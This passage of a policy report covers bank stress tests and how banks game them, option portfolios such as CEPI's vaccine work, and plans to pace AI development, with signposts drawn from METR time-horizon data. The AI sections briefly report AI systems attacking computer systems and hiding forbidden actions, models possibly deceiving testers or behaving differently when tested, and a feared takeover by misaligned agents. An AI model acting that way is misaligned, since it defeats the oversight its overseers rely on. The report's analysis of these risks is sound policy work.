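After the crisis, Congress made the stress test annual. At first, the Federal Reserve used the results to decide whether to block a bank's planned payouts to shareholders. Since 2020 it has used them to calculate the stress capital buffer, which is part of each bank's capital requirement. The requirement is a ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets. In that weighting, a Treasury bond counts as zero, most mortgages count at half their value, and most corporate loans count in full.

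The Fed takes a bank's balance sheet and uses its own models to project it a little over two years ahead under a severe recession. It finds the largest fall in the bank's capital ratio during that period and adds a year of planned dividends, also as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The bank's buffer is that total or 2.5%, whichever is larger:

Stress capital buffer = max(largest projected fall in the ratio + four quarters of dividends, 2.5%)

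Total requirement = 4.5% + stress capital buffer + any surcharge for globally important banks

Regulators can also impose a separate buffer that they raise and release over the credit cycle.

A hypothetical bank has $400 billion of risk-weighted assets and no surcharge. If its capital ratio falls by 2.6 points in the simulated recession and its dividends add 0.5 points, its buffer is 3.1% and its total requirement is 7.6%, or $30.4 billion. In a milder scenario, its ratio might fall by only 1.5 points. The sum would then be 2.0%, so the 2.5% floor would apply and the bank would need $28 billion. The choice of scenario changes the bank's capital requirement by $2.4 billion.

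The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) gives Goldman Sachs a stress capital buffer of 3.4% and a surcharge of 3.5%, which bring its total requirement to 11.4%. A bank that falls below its requirement faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and some bonuses. The largest buffer is 11.5%, for DB USA, Deutsche Bank's American holding company. But 14 of the 33 banks listed have the minimum buffer of 2.5%, two of them because they have not yet received a buffer based on a test. A slightly milder scenario would not change the buffers of banks already at the minimum.

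The rule is changing. Bank trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that it should publish its models and scenarios for public comment because it was using them to set binding requirements. In February 2026 the Fed froze existing buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models the public had commented on. It still ran a test this year, but the results did not change any bank's buffer. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) reported that 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion in the scenario and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%.

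On 30 September, the Fed voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its stress test scenarios and models every year and, starting in 2028, to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the year-to-year swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

### Gaming, published scenarios and false comfort

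A test that can cost a bank billions gives it a strong reason to prepare for the test instead of for a recession. Barr describes banks that bought "macro hedges" in the late 2010s, short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession was very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But a bank would have had to keep renewing them as the economy got worse, and their price would have become prohibitive just when it needed them. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

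Publishing scenarios and models in advance makes this kind of gaming easier. The Federal Reserve (2026) described its final scenarios for the 2026 test as "substantially similar" to those it had proposed the previous October. Banks also have an incentive to object only to the parts of a model that make them look weak, and Barr (2025) argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that this could lower requirements a little every year. He calculated that proposed changes to three of the Fed's models would have raised the projected capital of the tested banks by about $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to a fourth model to offset most of that increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

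The banks have a reasonable case too. A secret model can contain mistakes that nobody outside the Fed can find, and a bank can't plan its dividends well if a new model might change its capital requirement by billions. Barr replies that the Fed already publishes much about its methods, and that the trade associations want the equivalent of the exam questions in advance. He also cites the stress tests that regulators ran before 2008 on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed mortgage companies, which became formulaic and missed the companies' growing risks.

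The test can give false comfort even if nobody games it. The Fed's scenario assumes that interest rates fall in a recession, as they usually do. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) points out that this leaves out a recession in which inflation keeps rates high. The test counts the extra interest income that banks earn when rates are higher, but only part of the resulting fall in the value of the bonds and loans they already hold. Losses of this kind helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

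The 2024 test projected an average fall in capital of 2.8 percentage points. Two years later the figure was only 1.6, lower than in any other year since the Fed introduced the buffer, even though projected loan losses rose in 2026. The main reason was higher projected income, partly because of higher interest rates. The result therefore depends on leaving a scenario out of the test, much as the monitoring unit in the invented example won only when the team left out Take-Off. The Fed has explored a scenario with high inflation in a recession, but did not use the results to set capital requirements.

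Averaging could delay the correction. Suppose a bank's projected fall is 1.6 points one year and 3.0 the next because the Fed has started including a missing risk. Using the latest result alone would raise the bank's requirement by the full 1.4 points, while using the average, 2.3, would raise it by only 0.7 points in the first year. At present, projected falls are shrinking, so averaging makes requirements slightly stricter. The Levy Economics Institute's objection concerns what would happen when the trend reverses.

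Barr voted against the freeze because it left buffers at "outdated levels" (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026). But Risk Quantum's analysis, *DFAST 2026* (2026), found that 23 of the 30 banks with comparable results had smaller falls than in their previous test. It also found that the freeze denied 16 banks a possible reduction in their buffers, so for them the outdated levels were safer. Barr's objection still holds in principle, since risks could be growing the next time buffers are frozen.

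Barr would stop using the test to calculate requirements. He would set higher fixed requirements by regulation and let supervisors run several unpredictable scenarios each year to find weaknesses. This would remove much of the incentive to game the test and much of the legal case for publishing the models. He concedes that it would also make the requirements less sensitive to differences between banks. And a test that no longer affected requirements could end up like most scenario exercises, whose results nobody has to act on. This is less of a danger in banking than elsewhere, because supervisors can still demand changes from a particular bank.

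Large banks' capital ratios have risen from about 5% to 12% or more since the financial crisis. Barr credits the stress tests with part of the increase, but it's hard to say how much because international capital rules also became stricter in the same period.

### Why AI policy has no equivalent

Capital is an unusually convenient thing for banking regulators to require because it absorbs losses whatever caused them. The Fed doesn't need to predict the next crisis correctly to make banks safer. A bank that is short of capital can also fix the shortfall within months by selling shares or cutting dividends. AI safeguards are more specific, and protecting a model from theft does little to stop it from deceiving its users. An AI company that failed a test of whether its model hid its goals might not be able to fix the problem in six months, however much it spent.

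Losses from AI are also much harder to estimate than bank losses. The Fed had records of American banks' loan losses going back to 1920, so in 2009 it could compare its estimates with losses in the Great Depression. Nobody has similar records for AI agents that run critical systems or help someone make a virus. Analysts could still estimate the damage in Take-Off, but the figure would depend almost entirely on their assumptions, and a company would have good grounds to challenge a requirement based on it.

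The other obstacle is a lack of authority, which is perhaps easier to remove. Before 2009, bank supervisors already had detailed data on every bank and the legal power to act on it, and the crisis gave them political support and public money. A government that wanted to do the same with AI would need the power to demand information from developers and restrict those that failed. Many governments would also have to deal with developers based abroad.

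A government can, however, apply a similar formula to its own spending. A finance ministry could require a testing institute to hold contracts with enough outside testers to cover the gap between its own staff and the number it would need in the most demanding scenario, and never fewer than a set minimum. An institute with 200 testers and an estimated need for 350 in Open Frontier would hold contracts for 150. Someone else should produce the estimate, because the institute would have a reason to exaggerate it, just as banks have a reason to understate theirs.

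## Dividing a budget between acting now and keeping options open

Contracts with 150 outside testers would cost a government money every year, and in Slow Burn the government would probably never use them. They are worth the cost only if the chance of needing them and the harm they would prevent are large enough. An option portfolio applies the same reasoning to a whole budget, which may also include a large bet on one scenario.

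### Sorting proposals by their payoffs

The usual categories come from *Strategy Under Uncertainty* (1997), by the McKinsey consultants Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie. No-regrets moves are worthwhile in every scenario, and often include cutting costs or building skills. Options are modest first investments, such as a pilot or a licence for a new technology, that let a company expand or stop later. They bring large gains in some scenarios and small losses in others. Big bets, such as a new factory or an acquisition, also bring large gains in some scenarios, but large losses in others. A hedge is an option meant to limit the damage if a big bet fails.

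"No-regrets" sets a looser standard than regret as wind-tunnelling measures it. A no-regrets move only has to be better than doing nothing in every scenario, so it can still fall short of the best choice in some, as the invented testing institute did in Slow Burn.

To sort a list of proposals, a team can estimate each one's net gain or loss in every scenario, compared with not doing it. Proposals that gain in every scenario can go ahead. For the rest, the team should ask how much money it would lose in the worst scenario and whether it can pay in stages. Courtney and colleagues describe a telecommunications company that was considering a $1 billion investment in broadband networks in the early 1990s, when nobody could forecast demand for interactive television. Running trials first would let the company decide in stages whether to invest more.

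A proposal's category can depend on how a government carries it out. CFG suggested special zones for computing infrastructure as a policy worthwhile in every AI future. Simplifying planning rules in a zone costs little and may well fit that description. Building a power station there before any company has signed up is a big bet, because in Slow Burn the electricity might have few buyers. Officials will be tempted to call their own proposals no-regrets moves, so someone else should be required to identify the scenario in which each would waste the most money.

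For each option, the team should also write down which later choice it protects, who will make that choice, and what it costs to keep the option until then. Oil companies that set up small operations in China in the late 1970s thought they were securing a chance to compete there. Courtney and colleagues warn that when conditions are that uncertain, it is hard to tell whether such an investment reserves the right to play or "the right to lose". They advise choosing the cheaper foothold unless there is an explicit argument that a more expensive one would make later expansion easier.

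Hedges can be expensive too. FedEx could have leased cargo planes instead of buying them, to limit its losses if overnight delivery failed. But standard-size planes would have brought it under restrictive regulations, so its founder mostly stuck with big bets and nearly went bankrupt within two years. The article also cites Kodak, which was spending $500 million a year on digital photography and filed for bankruptcy in 2012. The article's examples illustrate the method but don't test it.

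### When building now beats waiting

Suppose a government is considering technology to verify that other countries have stopped training advanced AI. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the technology costs 1 unit to build now. It is worth 10 units if AI progress takes off, which has probability *p*, and nothing otherwise.

Building now yields 10*p* − 1. If the government waits and progress takes off, it can start a crash programme that costs 4 and works half the time. The expected value of that programme is 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. The government needs it only with probability *p*, so waiting yields *p*. Building now is better when 10*p* − 1 is greater than *p*, which happens when *p* exceeds one in nine, about 11%.

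Ministers only have to agree that the chance is above 11%. One who thinks it is 15% should therefore make the same decision as one who thinks it is 60%, even though the first sees an 85% chance that the money will be wasted.

That threshold depends little on the crash programme. It would fall only to 10% if the programme never worked, since the government wouldn't attempt it, and rise to 25% if it always worked. The value of the technology matters much more. If it were worth 100 instead of 10, building now would be better at any chance above about 2%. Officials who want to improve the estimate should put most of their effort into estimating what a verified agreement would be worth.

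A real option is a middle course between building and waiting. Suppose the government can spend 0.1 units to build a prototype and keep a small team together, which raises the crash programme's chance of success from 50% to 80%. The programme is then worth 8 − 4 = 4, so this choice yields 4*p* − 0.1.

| Chance of take-off | Build now | Prototype, then crash programme | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.80 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
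| 10% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.30 |

The prototype is the best choice when the chance is between about 3% and 15%. Below that range it isn't worth its price, and above it, building the finished technology is better. If the prototype cost 0.3 units instead of 0.1, it would be the best choice only between 10% and about 12%. When the finished technology is fairly cheap, an option has to be very cheap to be the better choice.

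The calculation assumes that the government notices take-off early enough to run the crash programme. If it noticed too late, waiting would be worth nothing and the prototype would have negative value. The calculation also assumes that verification has no value without take-off. If it were worth even 0.5 units in that case, perhaps for monitoring a narrower agreement, the threshold for building now would fall from 11% to about 6%.

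### CEPI and Disease X

The best-documented public option portfolio belongs to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. Its founders were responding to a failure to keep one such option open. Canadian government scientists had shown by 2005 that an experimental Ebola vaccine protected monkeys, but nobody had tested it in humans when Ebola broke out in West Africa in 2014. A trial in Guinea showed in 2015 that the vaccine worked, but by then the epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people, was already fading.

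CEPI launched at Davos in January 2017 with $460 million from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust. It planned to take vaccines for known threats, including Lassa fever, Nipah and the coronavirus MERS, through early human trials and then stockpile doses. The large final trial could wait, since it is usually the most expensive stage and needs an outbreak anyway. CEPI also funded vaccine-making methods, called platforms, that scientists can quickly adapt to a new virus.

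In February 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X", a placeholder for an epidemic caused by an unknown pathogen, to its list of priority diseases. Between December 2018 and February 2019, CEPI promised up to $53 million to three teams developing vaccine platforms, at Imperial College London, the University of Queensland and the German company CureVac. This was about 7% of the roughly $750 million CEPI had raised by the start of 2020. The Disease X label helped CEPI explain the spending but probably did not cause it, since CEPI had asked for platform proposals in 2017, before the label existed.

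Covid-19 was the kind of disease the planners had described. On 23 January 2020, the day Britain's neglected Pandemic Flu Readiness Board met again, CEPI announced funding for three vaccines against the new virus. One was Moderna's, developed with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). CEPI paid about $1 million to manufacture the first trial doses. A volunteer received one on 16 March, just over two months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. CEPI later committed several hundred million dollars each to the vaccines from Oxford and AstraZeneca and from Novavax, much of it for manufacturing.

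None of the three Disease X platforms produced an approved Covid-19 vaccine. Queensland's team stopped developing its vaccine in December 2020 because the vaccine caused false positives on some HIV tests. CureVac's first vaccine was only 48% effective, and Imperial's team did not take its vaccine into a final trial.

Earlier work on coronaviruses was more useful. Researchers funded by the NIH had worked out how to hold the MERS spike protein in the shape that best provokes immunity, and Moderna, Pfizer and Novavax used this method for Covid-19. Oxford began testing a MERS vaccine in people in 2018 with British government money, and its Covid-19 vaccine used the same carrier virus with a different spike gene. CEPI was one of several funders of MERS research and joined some of this work late.

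CEPI clearly reaches the third step of the evidence scale, because donors gave it money for preparedness. It also has a good claim to the fourth, because it released funds within two weeks of the genome's publication. Whether it reaches the fifth is harder to judge. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use, so getting them even a few weeks earlier would justify CEPI's whole budget. But Pfizer's vaccine, which CEPI did not fund, was the first of these to win approval in Britain and the United States, and the American government's billions mattered much more to Moderna than CEPI's $1 million. CEPI's clearest contribution was funding small things quickly while larger funders were still organising.

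The case also shows why it is unfair to judge options one at a time. An auditor reviewing the three platforms in 2022 would have found $53 million of commitments and no approved Covid-19 vaccine. The MERS work looked just as unproductive in 2019, since MERS had caused no pandemic. The next pandemic came from the same family of viruses partly by luck.

### Anthropic's research portfolio

Anthropic has described its safety research as a portfolio more explicitly than any other AI company. Its *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) set out three scenarios for how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

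If safety is fairly easy, the most useful research develops better ways of training models to behave well. If it is harder, Anthropic would depend more on research that tests whether those methods work. If it is nearly impossible, that testing would supply the evidence for halting AI development. Anthropic mainly aimed to help in the intermediate scenarios, where it thought safety research would make the biggest difference.

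Some of the research was also meant to show which scenario was real. A model that passes every safety test might be safe, or it might be deceiving its testers. Anthropic thought other methods had almost no chance of telling these cases apart, so it made "a big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network operates by examining its internal components. It hoped to inspect a model the way a programmer reviews code. This is only partly a big bet in Courtney and colleagues' sense, because failure would waste researchers' time but not threaten the company.

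*Core views* gives no budget shares, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic allocated to each scenario or whether the split later changed. There, Anthropic promises that the allocation will "rapidly adjust" to new information but does not say what information would lead it to shift money. The company has since published safety goals with target dates, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one completed in October 2026, but these don't show how Anthropic divides its budget either.

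Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models. Over the past year it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of how a model works, but was making better progress at translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now uses such tools in monitors that run on its products, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

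Lindsey gives several reasons, and the most pressing ones involve models that already exist. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

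This roughly matches *Core views*, which said Anthropic would change direction if other work looked more promising. The change puts the portfolio at the second step of the evidence scale, or at the third if researchers moved between projects, as the new focus implies. But Lindsey's reasons are recent incidents and technical results, so there is little sign that the three scenarios drove the decision.

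The time horizon is the most debatable part. If AI progress takes off within 18 months, a research programme that needs five years cannot help, and dropping it loses nothing. If progress takes ten years, a full understanding of models might be the only way to tell a safe model from a deceptive one, and the team will have postponed the work that could provide it. Dropping the programme makes most sense for someone who thinks fast progress is likely.

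Other companies are making the same choice, which is also a problem. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly useful problems. Each team may be right about its own work, but two of the field's leading groups have now cut back on the same long-term bet. A government or foundation that wanted to keep that option open could pay universities to continue the research, probably for much less than the companies spend.

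### The option to slow AI development

For pessimistic scenarios, Anthropic's 2023 portfolio called for raising the alarm and helping the world stop. In June 2026 the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, proposed something close to an option to stop. Its paper, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

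The paper argued that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Reuters (2026) reported that this would require agreement among several well-resourced labs and rules on what would start and end a pause and who would oversee it. A company could pause alone more easily, but this would mainly hand the lead to someone else. The institute planned to study and help build the necessary systems.

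In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The statement said that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to carry out a slowdown, and it did not call for an immediate one. This is the same argument for building early as in the verification example. John Schulman, who signed the statement, wanted the labs to start designing pacing mechanisms before the government got involved.

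*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

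If he is right, a crash programme for verification would have to finish very quickly, and the 50% chance of success in the invented example looks too high.

Five months after the July statement, much less exists than the companies and their employees have asked for.

| What a slowdown would need | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outsiders who can check a company's claims | At work inside Anthropic since October; OpenAI has promised to follow |
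| A channel to China for reporting incidents | The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline |
| Rules for starting and ending a slowdown | The Anthropic Institute has raised the question |
| Technology to check labs in other countries | Employees have asked the US government to support it |
| Legal permission for rivals to coordinate | Amodei has said that some forms of coordination will need government support |
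| A law limiting the speed of self-improvement | Amodei has proposed one |

The evaluators are the most substantial item. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started receiving employee-like access. Companies that signed a White House accord also pledged to work with outside evaluators.

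METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, since publishing research secrets would make a slowdown harder. But rival companies and foreign governments would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of the evidence, and an international agreement would need stronger proof than that.

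Anthropic has also delayed training at least once. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay on 30 November, the day Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In it, he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants companies to keep advancing, but more slowly. His proposal is therefore narrower than the one in Anthropic's June paper, which included a temporary pause.

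#### Antitrust and other obstacles

American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would make buildings unsafe. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

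Altman is right about much of the work. A company can admit evaluators, delay its own training run or publish its test results without agreeing anything with a rival. But a promise to train more slowly if rivals do the same, which would make a slowdown effective, could expose companies to antitrust claims. A government could prepare for this cheaply. Under the Defense Production Act, US officials can approve voluntary agreements among competitors, which gives them a defence against such claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the law in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during Covid-19. Officials could draft a similar agreement for AI now and leave it unsigned until they needed it, although they would have to check that the law fits this use.

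Some critics doubt that the companies want the option. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they were after rules that favoured them. Nolan notes that Anthropic published its June paper within days of filing confidentially for a stock market listing. Motives matter less if the companies are asking for tools that would also bind them, such as a legal speed limit. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes US AI legislation as largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

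### How option portfolios go wrong

Options expire, often without anyone noticing. Specialists let their security clearances lapse, and a prototype becomes useless when the hardware it was designed for changes. The option to slow AI may be expiring already. Amodei points out that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so the longest possible slowdown gets shorter if that lead shrinks. A slowdown among a few companies would also achieve less once developers elsewhere had published comparable models for anyone to download.

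Courtney and colleagues recommend re-examining options whenever an important uncertainty is resolved, and at least every six months. Most government budgets are annual, so a department would need to schedule an extra review. It could also set a deadline for using, renewing or dropping each option. Without one, a small project can survive for years because nobody has a reason to close it.

The opposite danger is that finance ministries cut options first, because an unused option looks like waste and few voters will miss it. CEPI asked for $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026, but at a London summit in March 2022, with Covid-19 still spreading, donors pledged just over $1.5 billion. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. It argued that these vaccines, the type Moderna and Pfizer made for Covid-19, protect poorly against respiratory infections.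 Politics may have mattered more than saving money, but the decision shows how easily one government can close many options at once.

Funders can make such cuts harder by signing multi-year contracts or pooling money, as CEPI's donors do, so that the programme survives if one donor leaves. Both methods also protect options that have stopped being useful, which seems acceptable for small outlays as long as someone outside the programme reviews them.

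Leaders can also use portfolios as a respectable way to avoid a decision. In the invented example, a government that put the chance of take-off at 30% and bought only the prototype would get 1.1 units of value instead of 2. Officials might still prefer the prototype because nobody gets blamed for a small waste. In Phadnis and colleagues' experiment, transport experts became more willing to choose flexible funding after working with scenarios. That may have been wise, but the study could not show that the flexibility was worth its cost.

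Amodei made a related argument in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that AI policies that keep options open had been the main focus but were no longer enough. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, whom two hobbits struggle to rouse before an army cuts down his forest.

The same criticism applies to Anthropic. It builds some of the most capable models in the world while researching how to make such models safe, and says that doing both is a way to pull the industry towards better practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this also pulls other companies into a faster race, and that the practices are still far from adequate. If he is right, the research does not hedge the risk, because building the models makes the bad scenario more likely. Anthropic replies that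 others would build such models anyway, and that a careful company at the front can raise standards in a way an outsider cannot.

A budget can make the choice between acting now and keeping options open harder to avoid if it lists the share of money behind each scenario, the probability that would justify that share, and the largest rejected proposal.

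## Choosing signposts that give enough warning

Keeping options open helps a government only if it notices when to use them. Signposts can help it notice, but officials often pick indicators because somebody already publishes them, and then nobody knows what to do when one changes. It is safer to choose indicators by asking what would make the plan fail.

### From assumptions to indicators

RAND researchers set out this approach, called assumption-based planning, in 1993. A team lists the assumptions behind its plan, then looks for something measurable that would show each one failing. Monitoring everything costs too much, so *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2017) recommends concentrating on the assumptions that matter most to the plan's success and are least certain to hold.

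The wind-tunnelling example used an invented policy that gives a government institute 30 days with each new AI model before release. That policy rests on four assumptions, each of which suggests a signpost.

| Assumption | Possible signpost |
|---|---|
| The government can compel the companies whose models matter | How many months the best downloadable model trails the best model the rule covers |
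| The danger starts at release | How many weeks companies use a model internally before releasing it |
| Thirty days is long enough | How many days the institute's most thorough test takes |
| Models behave the same in tests as in use | How often a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test |

Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, propose four criteria for checking a list of signposts: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. A signpost is relevant if a change in it would alter the decision, and observable if someone can measure it well enough to tell a real change from noise. A set of signposts is complete if it covers every critical assumption, and parsimonious if each signpost adds something the others don't.

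The second signpost in the table is relevant but hard to observe, because only the company knows when its staff started using a model. Access to internal evidence doesn't always solve the problem: in METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained unsure how to interpret it.

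A published definition can still leave room for dispute. One Anthropic threshold is met when progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the redacted public report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted version.

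It is hard to keep a list of signposts both complete and short. When the Dutch government's flood planners chose signposts, they produced two long lists, one for flooding and one for fresh water. Reviewers wanted an overview and a reason for each item, so the planners merged the lists and separated the indicators they needed from those that helped to explain them. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) describe this work in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* and warn that a list tied closely to one plan can miss developments the plan never considered. One remedy is to give someone the separate job of looking for developments that aren't on the list.

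Haasnoot and colleagues use slightly different criteria, requiring signposts to be measurable, timely, reliable, convincing, and connected to an institution that can act. Timely signposts are often less convincing. An indicator close to the cause of a change, such as global sea level, tends to move early and with less noise. Flood damage moves later and depends on many other things, but people find it convincing because it is what they care about. For AI, a test of hacking ability is an early indicator, and the number of break-ins by AI agents is a late one. In 2026, incidents seem to have influenced governments more than test scores have, so a monitoring system probably needs early indicators to start preparations and late ones to persuade people to pay.

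### Early signal, decision point and failure

The Dutch planners use dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method that treats a plan as a sequence of actions, each of which will eventually reach a tipping point, when it no longer meets its objective. Subtracting the next action's lead time from the tipping point gives the decision point, the latest moment when officials can start that action and still avoid a gap. The signal has to arrive before the decision point, so that officials have time to debate the next action, estimate its cost and approve it.

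Suppose a testing institute has 200 testers, and the number it needs grows by five each month. The tipping point comes when the need passes 200. If recruiting and training take 12 months, the decision point comes when the need reaches 140. If the finance ministry takes another six months to approve the money, the signal should come at 110, when almost half the staff seem to be surplus. A trigger set at 200 would leave the institute short of testers for at least 18 months.

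A signal doesn't have to be certain to justify action. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by how likely they would be to appear by chance if nothing had changed. A signal is strong if that probability is below 5%, moderate between 5% and 15%, and weak up to about 25%. A weak signal can justify research or design work, but building a large dike requires stronger evidence. They make an exception for projects that take 20 to 30 years, because acting on a weak signal may be better than waiting for a strong one that arrives too late. In some cases no signal could arrive early enough, and officials have to decide without one.

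### How early the work has to start

Sea level rises by millimetres a year, but AI abilities have been growing exponentially, so the gap between the decision point and the tipping point is much larger than intuition suggests. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, an estimate of the longest task an AI agent can complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not how long the AI works. The Government Office for Science, citing METR, gives a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling about every three months.

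If a safeguard takes nine months to build, AI will double its time horizon three times in the meantime. The work must therefore start at one-eighth of the level that calls for the safeguard. In general:

Starting level = level that calls for the safeguard ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

The table gives the starting level as a share of the level at which the safeguard must be ready.

| Lead time | Doubling every 3 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 6 months |
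|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 9 months | 13% | 18% | 35% |
| 12 months | 6% | 10% | 25% |
| 24 months | 0.4% | 1% | 6% |

The middle column uses METR's newest trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The last column is close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025.

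Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place by the time models can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 hours. If the safeguard takes nine months to build, work should have started when models could complete 20-hour tasks on the faster trend, or 28-hour tasks on the slower one. Models can now complete 40-hour tasks and would reach 160 hours in six or seven months, so a government that started today would finish two or three months late.

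This example counts only building time, but the delay also includes measurement and approval. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, sometimes publishes long after it starts, and does not measure every model. A company may also have used a model internally for months before METR can publish results. If measurement takes one month and ministers take two months to approve the money, a nine-month project has a 12-month lead time, so its signpost should be set at 6% to 10% of the critical level.

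With a 24-month lead time, the level at which preparation must start ranges from 0.4% to 6% depending on the doubling time, which is too wide a range to choose a sensible trigger. Shortening the lead time, for example by agreeing contracts and legal powers in advance, does more to make such a signpost useful than measuring it more precisely.

### Limits of the task-length figures

METR's original tests mostly used tasks that take people eight hours or less. METR introduced a larger set in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models succeeded at almost everything in it. From May, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, and a refreshed set with longer tasks didn't come out until November. For those six months, the most-watched signpost in AI couldn't properly distinguish the leading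 models, while their abilities probably doubled about twice.

The February estimate was already imprecise. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 after correcting a mistake in its statistical model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that this correction cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and for older models by less. Cotra's article *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom. At the faster pace, that gap is about 11 months of progress, which is longer than the safeguard's nine-month lead time.

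The growth rate of AI time horizons is much more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to nearly four months of progress. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

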